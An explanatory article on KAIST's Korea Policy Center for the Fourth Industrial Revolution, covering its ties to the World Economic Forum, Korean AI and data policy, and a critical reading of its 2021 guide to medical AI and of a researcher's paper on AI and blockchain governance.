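# KAIST's Korea Policy Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (KPC4IR): its publications on AI and data governance

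## The centre and its first year, 2017 to 2020

The Korea Policy Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (KPC4IR) is a technology policy research centre at KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon, South Korea. It opened in December 2019 in partnership with the World Economic Forum, the Swiss-based organisation best known for its annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is the Forum's name for the economic and social change caused by AI, big data, robotics and related technologies. The centre's main publication on AI is a 2021 guide for the general public on AI in healthcare decisions. Its researchers have also written papers and short articles on AI, blockchain and data under their own names.

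Most of this work concerns either data governance or trustworthy AI. Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, share and use data, and for what purpose. The OECD's *Improving data governance, sharing and use*, a chapter on Korea's public sector, uses the term for technical arrangements as well as policy and regulation. Trustworthy AI is a policy term for AI that meets requirements such as safety, fairness, transparency and robustness. Governments and companies list different requirements, so there is no single agreed test for trustworthy AI.

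### Origins

The centre grew out of an older KAIST unit, the Fourth Industrial Revolution Intelligence Center (FIRIC). KAIST founded FIRIC in July 2017 to lead international research and policy collaboration on the effects of new technologies. According to KAIST, FIRIC tracked emerging technologies in real time, produced long-term forecasts about technology and society, and looked for new approaches to policy and governance. Its stated purpose was "inclusive growth", meaning growth that benefits most of the population.

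So Young Kim, who became the centre's director, later put these events on a timeline in *Roles of the Fourth Industrial Revolution for Inclusive Growth during the Pandemic* (Kim, 2020). It starts with the Davos meeting of January 2016, whose theme was the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The next event is what Kim called the "AlphaGo Shock" of March 2016, when a Google DeepMind program beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in Seoul. The Forum opened its first Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco in March 2017, and Korea set up a presidential committee on the subject that October.

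Also in October 2017, KAIST and the Forum held a roundtable on the future of jobs and inclusive growth. It produced a letter of intent between the two institutions and an agreement between FIRIC and the San Francisco centre to work together on pilot projects in areas such as blockchain (a shared digital ledger that no single party controls) and precision medicine (treatment fitted to the individual patient).

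In April 2018 President Moon Jae-in and Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, agreed that Korea and the Forum would collaborate. Kim's timeline lists the Ministry of Science and ICT as a third partner, alongside KAIST and the Forum. The centre opened on 10 December 2019 with a round table of invited leaders. KAIST's event log describes it as founded jointly with the Forum to seek out "national and international strategies and policies" for the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

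### Affiliation with the Forum

KAIST announced its centre as "an affiliate center" of the World Economic Forum's centre. The Forum runs its centres as a network in which governments, companies and researchers draft rules for a new technology together, test them in one country and then offer them to others. In January 2019 it gave the example of a drone regulation that it had helped Rwanda write and was promoting across Africa and Asia (World Economic Forum, 2019). It also planned guidelines for government use of AI, which the United Kingdom would be among the first to pilot. Affiliate centres were to "accelerate and scale" such pilots.

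An affiliate needs a local host, which may be a ministry, a foundation or an employers' association. Affiliation mainly gives it access to the World Economic Forum's resources, which the Forum's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2022-2023* (2024) lists as its communities, initiatives, convening power, infrastructure and visibility. It gives a centre no regulatory power, and a framework the centre helps design takes effect only if a government adopts it.

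It is harder to establish how formal KAIST's affiliation was and how long it lasted. The Forum used the label "affiliate" loosely in those years. Workplace Insight's *World Economic Forum announces expanded global network to shape policy* (2018) reported that new affiliate centres would open in India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, but a year later the Forum called the centres in Colombia, Israel and the Emirates the network's first affiliates. The Forum's January 2024 report counts 19 centres and includes a timeline of when each one joined. No Korean centre appears in either, although the South African and Turkish centres do, and both were active only until 2023.

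Later that year the Forum founded a Korean centre with a different partner, Gyeonggi, the province that surrounds Seoul. The World Economic Forum's *Republic of Korea Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Launch in* (2024) announced that the centre would focus on start-ups, smart manufacturing and AI. Schwab spoke of a "long-standing partnership" with Korea, but the announcement does not mention KAIST. The provincial governor who signed the agreement, Kim Dong-yeon, had discussed a Korean centre with Schwab in 2018 as deputy prime minister, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Dong-yeon*. Most likely, KAIST had a working partnership with the Forum from 2017, but by 2024 the Forum no longer counted the KAIST centre as a member of its network, if it ever had.

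### Staff and mission

So Young Kim became head of the centre on 1 March 2020. Jeong reported the appointment in the newspaper *Asia Economy*, along with several at KAIST's Global Strategy Institute. Kim had already been involved in the project as the contact for FIRIC. A profile by GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, describes Kim as a political economist with a doctorate from Northwestern University who had headed KAIST's graduate school of science and technology policy. Kim's research covers government funding of science, the scientific workforce and the global governance of emerging technologies. Kim already knew the ministries from sitting on government committees on subjects including research evaluation and spent nuclear fuel.

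Three other people appear repeatedly in the centre's work. Kibae Kim was a principal researcher and wrote for the World Economic Forum's website (World Economic Forum, *Kibae Kim*). Cornelius Kalenzi was a researcher. Hyeon Dae (Heidi) Rha handled enquiries in 2020 under the heading "FIRIC / KPC4IR", which suggests that FIRIC, the older unit, continued inside or alongside KPC4IR.

KAIST groups the centre's activities under four verbs. "We research" covers the monitoring and forecasting that FIRIC was already doing, along with studies of social and economic effects. "We pilot" means developing and testing policy frameworks with the Forum and the Korean government. "We lead" covers conferences and leadership round tables, and "we engage" covers policy seminars with lawmakers, officials and think tanks. The stated aim of this engagement is to shift national policy "to focus not just on regulation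 but also promotion".

The public record is much fuller for some of these activities than for others. In late 2022, KAIST logged regular seminars at the centre on retraining workers in Singapore and on digital therapy, a visit from the commission that advises the German government on research, and a memorandum of understanding with the African Development Bank. No completed policy pilot appears in that log or in the one for the months around the opening.

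### Korean policy on AI and data, 2019 to 2020

The centre wanted more promotion of AI, and the government was already inclined to provide it. Korean AI policy in the late 2010s was mainly industrial policy, and many officials worried that early regulation would stifle innovation. In January 2019 the ministries concerned jointly issued *데이터·AI경제 활성화 계획*, a five-year plan to stimulate the data and AI economy. They estimated Korea's trade in data at about 500 billion won in 2017, one four-hundredth of the American level, and rated the country's AI technology at 78, against 100 for the United States. Their remedies were mostly on the supply side: 100 centres to collect data, ten platforms on which to combine and trade it, and 1,640 vouchers a year to help smaller firms pay for it.

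The national AI strategy, whose slogan was to turn Korea from an IT power into an AI power, followed in December 2019, the month the centre opened. 이, 남 and 최 (2022), of Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, summarise the strategy's core goals in *인공지능 통계체계 구축을 위한 기획연구* as a more competitive AI industry and "people-centred" AI, both meant to improve lives and national competitiveness. According to a slide summary, *Korea National AI Strategy* (2023), the government would pursue the strategy partly by reforming education so that every citizen could use software and AI, giving companies and developers more freedom to experiment, and turning the presidential committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution into a government-wide AI committee.

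In January 2020, the National Assembly amended the Personal Information Protection Act, the Credit Information Act and the law on information and communications networks. The changes took effect that August. Their main innovation was a legal category of pseudonymised data, which is personal data altered so that nobody can identify the individual without additional information, such as a separately held key. Organisations may process such data without the person's consent for statistics, scientific research (including privately funded research) and archiving in the public interest. In *Korea is leading an exemplary AI transition. Here’s how*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, the government wrote that it had amended its three main privacy laws "to promote data use".

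A hospital that wants to train a diagnostic model on ten years of scans, for example, can hardly ask every patient for permission, and under the amended law it may not have to. But patients then lose a say over one use of their records, and anyone who holds enough other data about them can sometimes trace pseudonymised records back to them.

The strategy had also promised ethical standards for AI, and the Ministry of Science and ICT, 과기정통부 (2020), published them with a state research institute on 23 December 2020. A working group of specialists had begun in April by comparing Korean and foreign principles. It then spent three months consulting academics, companies and civic groups, and the ministry held a public hearing on the draft on 7 December. The highest value in the text is "humanity". Under it stand three principles:

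- Human dignity: people have a worth that no machine can replace, and AI must not harm their lives or their mental and physical health.
- The public good of society: AI should serve the welfare of as many people as possible and remain accessible to vulnerable groups.
- Fitness for purpose: AI is a tool for human life, and the way people develop and use it must itself be ethical.

Ten requirements make these principles more practical: human rights, privacy, respect for diversity, prevention of harm, public benefit, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency. Some are fairly concrete. Under safety, developers should try to give users a way to control a system that makes an obvious error. Under transparency, providers should tell people in advance that a product uses AI and what risks it carries. Under data management, organisations should keep data quality high enough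 to limit bias and use data only for its intended purpose. This limit on use is in tension with the new data laws, which were meant to let organisations reuse pseudonymised data for research that the original consent did not cover.

The ministry called the voluntary standards a moral and self-regulatory norm, not a binding law or guideline, and said they should not hold back research or burden companies. It also declined to rank the principles. Where two of them conflict, as transparency and privacy easily can, the people affected are supposed to find a compromise through discussion. Checklists for developers, providers and users were to follow. Korea did not pass a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, until December 2024. The ministry's announcement does not name the working group's members or mention KAIST or the centre.

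### The first year's events

The pandemic reached Korea within weeks of the centre's opening and set the agenda for its first year. In October 2020 the centre held an online conference, "The Risk Quotient 2020", with the Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk at the National University of Singapore, which had run the series since 2018 and was later a partner in the healthcare guide. According to Hwang's *'COVID-19 and Brave New World' Highlighted at KAIST on the 29th*, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University spoke on China's response to the virus, and Danny Quah of the Singapore university's public policy school spoke on ways out of the crisis. The panels covered digital innovation, education and labour, technology leadership and Asia's digital economy. KAIST reported that So Young Kim hoped the event would be a "springboard" for cooperation among Asian countries.

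Kim set out a fuller argument on 1 December 2020, at an international conference on technologies to combat the pandemic. Kim first cited forecasts of the fall in world output for 2020, which stood at 3.0 per cent in April, 5.2 per cent in June and 4.4 per cent in October. The only source given on the slide is the International Monetary Fund's April outlook, but the June figure matches the World Bank's forecast for that month; the Fund's own June forecast was a fall of 4.9 per cent. Kim then argued that COVID-19 was speeding up the Fourth Industrial Revolution, much as the Second World War had opened an age of science and technology, because digital tools had to keep supply chains open and people connected while factories, transport and tourism stood still.

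The examples came from several fields. The Canadian company BlueDot combined more than 100 datasets, including air travel data, to follow outbreaks. The Korean operator SK Telecom offered virtual tours of a palace to people who could not travel. Contact tracing was the most instructive example because the technology did not yet work well. Tracing apps estimate the distance between two phones from the strength of a Bluetooth signal, but walls, pockets and the position of the body distort the signal. An American research challenge therefore invited teams to improve the estimate by applying machine learning to the signal and to data from the phones' other sensors.

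Kim then turned to inclusive growth, where the evidence was thinner. Kim cited a 2020 study in which the Forum and the consultancy PwC looked at 300 applications of new technology and concluded that technologies already in use could help to meet more than 70 per cent of the targets under the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. That figure is an estimate of potential and does not show whether poor countries can pay for the technology or run it. Rwanda was the stronger example. By May 2019 drones from the company Zipline carried more than 60 per cent of blood deliveries outside the capital. The government had worked with the Forum's San Francisco centre on performance-based drone rules, which set the level of safety operators must reach but let them choose how to reach it. The cabinet approved the rules in 2018, and new drone businesses in crop spraying, surveying and inspection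 followed.

Kim concluded that, for any technology, "how it is used and by whom" matters more than when or how someone invents it. The Rwandan case supports the point about use, since a rule helped a service to spread, but it offers less evidence about who benefits. The slides contain no figures on incomes, jobs or access by social group, in Rwanda or in Korea, so the claim that these technologies make growth more inclusive remains a hope supported by one good example. Much of the material also came from the Forum, the centre's own partner. The talk is still the clearest statement from the first year of the director's view of regulation, which was that a well-designed rule can promote a technology. That view is close to the centre's declared aim for Korean policy.

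### What the centre published

Conferences and talks made up most of the centre's visible output in 2020. KAIST's research site lists two items under the centre's name: the Risk Quotient conference and the following year's healthcare guide. It lists no policy briefs or issue reports, which Korean policy institutes usually publish.

Other work appeared under the names of individual researchers. KAIST records a paper that Cornelius Kalenzi presented at the AI for Social Good Summit, a meeting of academics and officials on research for Southeast Asia, and staff also wrote short articles for the Forum and other outlets. These pieces name the centre as the author's employer, but their recommendations are not necessarily the centre's own. By contrast, the centre published the healthcare guide as an institution, with partners in Singapore and the United Kingdom.

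## The 2021 guide to AI in healthcare decisions

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Support Healthcare Decisions* is a guide of about two dozen pages. The centre wrote it with the Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk in Singapore, its partner in the 2020 conference, and Sense about Science, a British charity that promotes the sound use of evidence in public life. They released it in English and Korean in August 2021.

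The guide is for patients, journalists, policymakers, clinicians and health officials, who often have to judge a medical AI product without being able to inspect it. It gives them questions to ask whoever is developing, buying or using the product. It covers tools that support clinicians (such as software that reads scans), tools that patients use themselves, and tools for hospital administration and drug development.

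### How the partners wrote it

The work took a year, and the partners presented the result at a workshop on 15 August 2021. The team interviewed more than 30 AI developers, health practitioners, policymakers and governance specialists, according to *Understanding Public Perceptions for Applied Data Science* (2022), a summary of the workshop by the NUS Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk. So Young Kim, Cornelius Kalenzi, Heidi Rha and postdoctoral researcher Moonjung Yim worked on the guide for the centre. According to KAIST, the Korean contributors came from its departments, two hospitals, two policy research institutes and VUNO, a medical AI company whose product is one of the guide's main examples.

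Most of the guide's questions predate it. Sense about Science (2019) had published a general guide to data science with three headings: where does it come from, what assumptions are being made, and can it bear the weight being put on it? Tracey Brown, the charity's director, told the workshop that some of those questions were the first steps towards the healthcare guide. The medical cases, several of them Asian, are new. The healthcare guide drops some useful technical content, including the explanation of sensitivity and specificity, two basic measures of a diagnostic test.

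Brown called the charity's method "public-led, expert-fed". Its staff first find out what an audience wants to know, then consult specialists and test the result on users. The partners thank members of the public for helping to develop and test the guide but do not say how many took part, and the 30 or so interviews were with professionals. This makes it hard to tell how far the public led the project.

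### Privacy and reliability

The partners argue that public debate about medical AI often raises privacy but neglects reliability, perhaps because people do not know how to question it. They point out that nobody would accept a technology based on a ten-person study just because the researchers had kept the participants' data safe. This is a good argument for asking about both privacy and reliability, but the guide cites no survey or study of press coverage to support its claim about public debate. Specialists were discussing reliability, though. At the same workshop, Joon Beom Seo, a radiologist who contributed to the guide, presented a Korean white paper on medical AI that had safety and reliability as one of its four main headings.

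"Reliability" has several meanings in the guide. The glossary defines it as how trustworthy an AI is, or how consistently it produces wanted results without unwanted ones. It also gives a technical meaning, the ability to produce the same result every time. On a later page, the word refers to performance on data the model has not seen before. Software that makes the same wrong diagnosis every time is reliable only in the technical sense. Generalisability is a separate term for whether a conclusion drawn from one set of data holds more widely. A tool that can help diagnose bone conditions in only some demographic groups is not generalisable.

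To scrutinise reliability, the guide recommends five checks:

- The source of the data is known.
- Someone collected or selected the data for the purpose it now serves.
- The developers have clearly stated the limitations and assumptions for that purpose.
- They have addressed biases.
- Someone has properly tested the product in the real world.

The three main questions help readers find out whether anyone has made these checks.

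### What data is it based on?

This question has three parts: how developers collected the data, whether it represents the patients clinicians will use the product on, and whether the patterns in it are accurate. The guide's running example is a hypothetical model that predicts relapse among people who have recovered from alcohol addiction. If the data comes only from medical records, the model could miss major factors such as unemployment, as well as people who avoid medical services altogether.

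The partners prefer experimental data, which researchers collect to answer a specific question, over records kept for other reasons. They list four signs of a good experiment: a large sample, a control group, estimates of error and a discussion of how far the findings extend to real life. They leave out random allocation, which Sense about Science had included in 2019 and illustrated with hormone replacement therapy. Health records had suggested that women who took the therapy had fewer heart problems. But wealthier women were more likely to receive it, and it was their wealth that protected them. A large randomised trial found that the treatment was slightly bad for the heart.

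On representation, the guide describes a skin-cancer system in Germany whose training images came mainly from fair-skinned people in the United States, Australia and Europe, so it may misdiagnose lesions on darker skin. The partners conclude that the system can still help some patients, but that health services in multiracial countries need to know about this gap in the training data.

The guide is less careful about LumiHealth, an activity app from Apple and Singapore's Health Promotion Board. It warns that healthier people tend to use health apps, which skews the data. It exempts LumiHealth from this concern because the app did not rely on "volunteer-contributed datasets", but it says earlier that the app's recommendations draw on data from consenting users. The only source it cites for the app is the app's own website.

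TraceTogether, Singapore's COVID-19 contact-tracing app, shows how privacy can affect reliability. Phones with the app exchanged Bluetooth signals and stored encrypted records of close contacts for 21 days. If a user tested positive, the health ministry could decipher the records, with the user's authorisation, and call the contacts. About 30 per cent of the population had downloaded the app by June 2020, three months after its launch, but the guide gives 50 to 70 per cent as necessary. Many people saw the app as surveillance. Coverage falls faster than adoption because both people in an encounter need the app. If users and non-users mix at random, 30 per cent adoption covers only 9 per cent of encounters, and 70 per cent adoption covers 49 per cent.

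Singapore reached 70 per cent adoption after the government handed out a separate device with the same function. The guide does not explain why people who feared surveillance by phone accepted a government tracking device, so mistrust may be only part of the explanation. Its account of TraceTogether also does not mention AI, and the case is mainly about whether a digital system will get enough data to work.

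The third part of the question concerns chance. A program that searches enough variables will find some that rise and fall together by chance, a problem known as data dredging. The guide recommends starting with a specific question and testing the model on independent data. Sense about Science had also advised readers to ask whether analysts had corrected their statistics for the number of relationships they searched.

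### What assumptions is the AI making about patients and disease?

The guide has four sub-questions here: whether the model captures the right relationship, whether the variables left out are really irrelevant, whether the results generalise, and whether AI removes human prejudice from decisions.

The guide uses VUNO's BoneAge software as its example of generalisability. The software estimates the age of a child's bones from a medical image, and doctors compare the result with the child's actual age to see whether growth is too fast or too slow. VUNO built it on South Korean data and validated it with data from several countries. Because bone growth can vary with ethnicity, the guide advises retraining or fine-tuning the algorithm for Caucasian, Native American and African patients. This is reasonable advice, but the guide gives no accuracy figure for any group, so readers cannot tell how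 large the problem is. The guide's source for the example is VUNO's product page.

According to the guide's case about prejudice, the University of Chicago's hospital system developed an AI in 2017 to predict how long patients would stay, so that doctors could prioritise those who might leave soon and free up beds. Postcode was one of the best predictors, and patients from poor neighbourhoods stayed longer, so the AI favoured richer patients, who were more often white. The partners write that it diverted treatment from poorer patients and "exacerbated existing racial health inequalities".

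There is no evidence that this happened. In UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*, Marshall Chin, a professor of healthcare ethics there, says the hospital's analysts found that adding postcodes made their model more accurate. They then saw what this "would have led to" and took the problem to the hospital's diversity and equity committee. Chin says that unfairness of this kind is "happening here", but describes the harm from this model only as something that would have followed. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018), which Chin co-wrote, presents the same case as hypothetical. Neither account reports that the hospital deployed the model with postcodes. The resource at stake was the help of case managers, who clear obstacles to discharge, rather than medical treatment.

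The guide is only partly right about what went wrong. It stresses that a postcode does not cause a long stay, and that poverty is the missing variable behind both. But a predictor does not have to be a cause, and the postcodes did improve the predictions. The problem was the plan to give extra help to the patients who were likely to leave soonest anyway, and a more accurate model would have identified those patients more reliably. Rajkomar and colleagues discuss adjusting the thresholds so that each group receives a proportionate share of the resource, a remedy the guide does not include.

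### How much decision weight can it bear?

The last question covers how well the AI performs, whether anyone has properly scrutinised its reliability, and whether its recommendation is useful in the real world. The guide warns readers not to rely on accuracy alone. If 10 of 100 recovering alcoholics relapse within two years, a model with 85 per cent accuracy could miss every relapse, because it is wrong about 15 of the 100.

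The following comparison extends the guide's example with figures that are not from the guide. Two models are each right about 85 of 100 patients, but one misses all ten relapses and raises five false alarms, while the other catches all ten and raises 15 false alarms.

| | Misses all ten relapses | Catches all ten relapses |
|---|---|---|
| Relapses correctly predicted | 0 | 10 |
| Relapses missed | 10 | 0 |
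| False alarms | 5 | 15 |
| Patients correctly cleared | 85 | 75 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 100% |
| Specificity | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 0% | 40% |
| Negative predictive value | 89.5% | 100% |

Sensitivity is the share of actual relapses that the model predicts, and specificity is the share of people without a relapse whom it correctly identifies. Positive predictive value is the share of "relapse" predictions that are correct, and negative predictive value is the same share for "no relapse" predictions. A clinic that wants to offer extra counselling would find the first model useless and the second quite helpful, although 15 of the 25 people the second flagged would not have relapsed. A program that predicted "no relapse" for everyone would be 90 per cent accurate, which is higher than either model.

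Predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If the second model kept the same sensitivity and specificity in a group of 1,000 people of whom only 10 relapsed, it would raise 165 false alarms, and fewer than 6 per cent of its alarms would be right. A larger share of a product's alarms can therefore be wrong in a new hospital even if its sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

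Real products involve the same trade-off. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* includes a test by Ferris and colleagues in which software caught 96 per cent of melanomas, while certified dermatologists caught 64.7 per cent. But the software correctly cleared only 42.5 per cent of harmless lesions, while the dermatologists cleared 65.4 per cent.

The guide's clearest numerical error is in its comparison of software with dermatologists. It states that the German system correctly classified nearly 87 per cent of suspicious lesions, compared with 79 per cent for 58 dermatologists. *Man against machine* (2018), the study it cites by Haenssle and colleagues, does not report those shares. The 79 is apparently the dermatologists' average "area under the curve" of 0.79; the software scored 0.86. This measure is the chance that a method will rate a randomly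 chosen melanoma as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lesion, so guessing scores 0.5. The only figure close to 87 per cent in the study's abstract is 86.6 per cent, the dermatologists' sensitivity.

ecancer's *AI surpasses dermatologists at diagnosing skin cancer* gives a like-for-like comparison. When the software was set to clear the same share of harmless lesions as the dermatologists, 71.3 per cent, it caught 95 per cent of melanomas and they caught 86.6 per cent. The software did better, so the guide's general point still holds. But the test used 100 images, and the dermatologists improved when they also had clinical information about the patient. The result comes from test conditions, and the guide is right to call it only "one good sign".

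The partners recommend testing on "independent datasets", for which developers ideally hold back part of the training data. Held-back data can reveal that a model has merely memorised its examples, but it comes from the same hospitals and the same kinds of patients, so it is not independent enough to test whether the model generalises. The partners also recommend external validation, in which outside experts test the product in real use.

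Google's eye-screening system in Thailand shows why this is necessary. Nurses there photographed the eyes of people with diabetes and sent the images to a specialist, and results could take ten weeks. The AI could produce a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy of 90 per cent according to the guide. In the clinics, however, it rejected more than a fifth of the images because their quality was too low. If the 90 per cent held for all the images it accepted, the AI would have given a correct result for fewer than 72 of every 100 photographs.

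An earlier validation, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), could not have revealed this problem because all 25,326 of its images, taken from Thailand's national screening programme, were good enough to grade. The guide attributes the later failure to nurses' lack of confidence in taking good pictures. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. Their paper, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, describes the causes more broadly, as social and environmental factors that affected both the software and the nurses' work.

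### Questions without duties

The guide's strength is that a patient or reporter can use it without any mathematics. A vendor should be able to answer a question such as "Does the data include people like me?", and a vague reply is also informative. The partners hope for a "virtuous circle" in which more people ask such questions, more people in authority expect them, and standards rise.

However, the guide does not require anyone to answer its questions. It sets no minimum performance, assigns no duties to developers or hospitals, and proposes no penalty for products that fail. The introduction raises the question of who is accountable if things go wrong, but the later pages do not settle it. The guide comes closest to setting a threshold when it advises that a lifestyle app may need to be only "roughly reliable", while products whose mistakes would be serious need strong evidence from tests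 and trials.

The guide's lack of fixed numbers is defensible, because the right standard depends on the use. Rajkomar and colleagues recommend equal sensitivity across groups when the main danger is a missed patient, and equal specificity when false alarms lead to unnecessary biopsies. The guide's failure to name these measures at all is harder to defend, since a reader who has learned to distrust "85 per cent accurate" needs to know what to ask for instead.

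Patients also cannot question a system they have never heard of. Edward Choi, a KAIST computer scientist who contributed to the guide, said at its launch workshop that visible medical AI goes through an approval process, but "invisible" AI, such as software that allocates medicines between departments, may not. Choi added that many people do not understand the technology and that companies do not want to disclose it. The Chicago model was an invisible tool, and the hospital's own analysts found the problem. Three years after the guide, Junhewk Kim (2024), of Yonsei University, reviewed work on public involvement in healthcare AI and still found few detailed strategies for putting it into practice.

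Hospitals can do more than patients to answer the question about prejudice. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, a 2025 study from the University of California, Davis, examines a model that the university's health system uses to find patients at high risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay in the next 12 months, so that care managers can help them. The researchers compared predicted with actual visits by ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood. The model's purpose also avoids the mistake in the Chicago plan, because the extra help is meant for the people most likely to get worse.

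### Can AI make clinical decisions?

The guide states that current AI "cannot perform complex tasks such as making clinical decisions", and predicts that this will remain true for the near future. Its claim about AI's ability was already too broad in 2021, because the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised a system called IDx-DR in 2018 to make a narrow clinical decision, screening for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image.

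Google's system later recommended referrals in real time. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the software detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7 per cent accuracy among 7,651 patients in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. Retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure, and doctors could overrule the software's recommendations.

More recent research mostly assumes the same division of labour. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 studies of how AI affects decisions that doctors and patients make together (its abstract gives 66, but its percentages fit 78). It describes AI as a possible "co-decision maker" alongside health professionals. In one of the studies, people who had had bowel surgery wanted predictive software in the operating theatre to advise the surgeon, who would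 be free to depart from its recommendation.

The review provides good evidence of what patients and researchers want. Its evidence of what AI can do is poor, because 30 of the 78 studies were conceptual papers and only six were experiments. Six studies dealt with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the review covers nothing published after June 2025. It therefore does not support the claim that today's models are incapable of making clinical decisions.

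The guide's other statement, "The doctor makes the final decision", is easier to defend because it is about responsibility, but its value depends on how closely the doctor checks the model's output. Rajkomar and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which clinicians trust a model even when it is wrong, and of the opposite habit of dismissing alerts after too many false ones. Having a specialist read every image, as in the Thai study, guards against automation bias but takes up the specialist time the software was supposed to save.

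## Researchers' papers and articles on AI, blockchain and data, to 2022

Cornelius Kalenzi's *Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain* (2022), a paper in *Frontiers in Research Metrics and Analytics*, is about who should make the rules for new technology in general. Kalenzi was one of the centre's contributors to the healthcare guide, which covers what to ask about an AI product but not who should make developers answer.

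The paper, like the articles discussed below, appears under its author's name and is not a declared position of the centre. The journal includes a note to that effect. The centre lists no brief on data governance or blockchain, so these signed works are the closest thing to proposals from it on either subject.

### What the paper surveys

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. Each new block of entries includes a digital fingerprint of the block before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match and the other computers can reject the change. People can therefore exchange money or records without a bank or registry in the middle. Cryptocurrencies are the best-known use, but the Korean government had broader hopes. KISA's *Blockchain technology diffusion strategy* (2020) describes transparent, unalterable data as a basis for a society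 built on trust.

Kalenzi defines governance as the methods the public and private sectors use to monitor a technology, to promote it and to limit its risks. He counts more than 200 sets of AI principles since 2017 and more than 450 proposals to regulate digital innovation, over 200 of them in Europe. He found no account of how the organisations behind these efforts work "for, with, and against each other".

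Kalenzi sorts the organisations into industry, civil society and the public sector, lists what each does and why, and then judges their relative power. He says, for example, that big technology companies want profit, while regulators want public safety and consumer protection. He assigns these motives himself and did not interview anyone to check them. He gives no rule for choosing his cases, and about 20 of the 51 entries in his reference list are news reports. He repeatedly and fairly describes the analysis as preliminary.

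### Companies, campaigners and governments

In the United States, companies write many of their own rules. Kalenzi complains that they sell products first and deal with ethics later. Makers of smart speakers kept selling them after a UN report found that voice assistants entrenched gender bias, and promoters of new cryptocurrencies sold the public tokens that proved worthless. Companies have also set up ethics committees, published principles and founded associations such as the Partnership on AI. But the committees only advise, the principles are not binding, and no outsider audits the results. Kalenzi largely agrees with critics who call this "ethics washing".

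His main argument against self-regulation is that a company that follows ethical guidelines bears costs that a less scrupulous competitor avoids. He also quotes a weaker comparison with driving, where everyone has to keep to the same side of the road. Drivers mostly follow that rule without enforcement because they gain nothing by switching to the wrong side, whereas a company can gain by breaking a costly rule that its rivals keep. Voluntary agreement may therefore be enough for a shared technical format, but an expensive safeguard needs someone who can punish those who ignore it.

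Kalenzi's second group, "user-centric organizations", includes campaign groups, news media and standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. It also includes the World Economic Forum, an odd choice because the Forum's members are large companies. The Forum was the centre's partner, and Kalenzi had recently been a fellow there, according to the slides of Kalenzi's July 2021 talk, *Collaborative Networks and Incubators for Development, Adoption and Diffusion of 4IR Technologies*.

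He concludes that civil society has "no teeth" and will stay weak unless it starts to certify products. But he also reports that Facebook changed its advertising system after reports of discrimination, and he credits complaints by the privacy group NOYB with ending Safe Harbor, an agreement that let companies move Europeans' data to the United States. In fact, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, before NOYB existed, in a case brought by Max Schrems, who later founded the group. Both changes came through legal action, since Facebook changed its system as part of a legal settlement. Campaigners may not need to certify products if they can invoke a binding law.

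Kalenzi finds governments much better at promoting technology than at regulating it. The US Senate passed a $250 billion technology bill in June 2021, and Korea had its Digital New Deal, a large investment plan for AI, data and 5G networks. Regulation varied far more. China banned all cryptocurrency transactions, while the United States and the United Kingdom relied on warnings and fines. Most governments, he argues, lack the skills and money to monitor fast-changing digital services. International bodies have not solved this problem. The OECD's AI principles of May 2019 are not binding, and he dismisses such groupings as "rich nations' clubs" that leave out the Global South.

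He finds overall that the three groups agree on principles but act differently because their motives differ. He therefore forecasts that self-regulation will become established where technology companies are strong, that comprehensive law will remain mainly European, and that middle powers such as Singapore and New Zealand will combine public funding with mostly non-binding rules. He expects most other countries to wait and see.

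Kalenzi's categories are too inconsistent to support much forecasting. He groups China with the European Union as a strict regulator in one passage and with the United States as a self-regulator in another. He lists France and Sweden among the soft-law countries, although EU data protection law binds both. Comprehensive legislation has also spread further outside Europe than he expected. Korea has since adopted the AI Basic Act, which Choi, Ko and colleagues, in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, call a "watershed moment".

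### Do AI and blockchain need the same rules?

Kalenzi treats the two technologies together because both are widely used and can harm people in many countries at once. He concedes that they differ in origin and maturity, and suggests that later research should study them separately.

The differences matter for regulation. An AI system usually has an identifiable developer or operator, whom a regulator can order to correct or withdraw it, although a model that anyone can download is an exception. Judging the system is hard because nobody can fully predict its errors. Anyone can inspect the transactions on a public blockchain, but there may be no single operator for a regulator to give orders to. *Decentralizing the future* (2026) describes a further conflict between the right under European law to have personal data erased and the design of a blockchain, which is meant to keep every entry.

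The case for treating AI and blockchain together is stronger when it comes to companies. Much of the cryptocurrency trade passes through exchanges such as Binance, which, Kalenzi writes, handled billions of dollars in assets without an office or regulatory oversight. A state can regulate an exchange without controlling the ledger. Korea did so by amending its law on reporting financial transactions in March 2020. According to KISA, virtual asset businesses had to report to the authorities and follow rules against money laundering from March 2021. Large companies that operate across borders are a problem for both technologies. Most of the paper is about these companies, with little on problems specific to a shared ledger or a learning algorithm.

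### What the evidence supports

Kalenzi's case against leaving rules to industry rests on controversies, and the two most prominent support it less clearly than he suggests. He writes that Google and Amazon continued disputed projects despite protests. But Google announced in June 2018, two months after the staff protest he cites, that it would not renew its contract for AI work with the Pentagon, and Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software in 2020. Pressure had some effect in both cases without a law, though the companies remained free to reverse their decisions.

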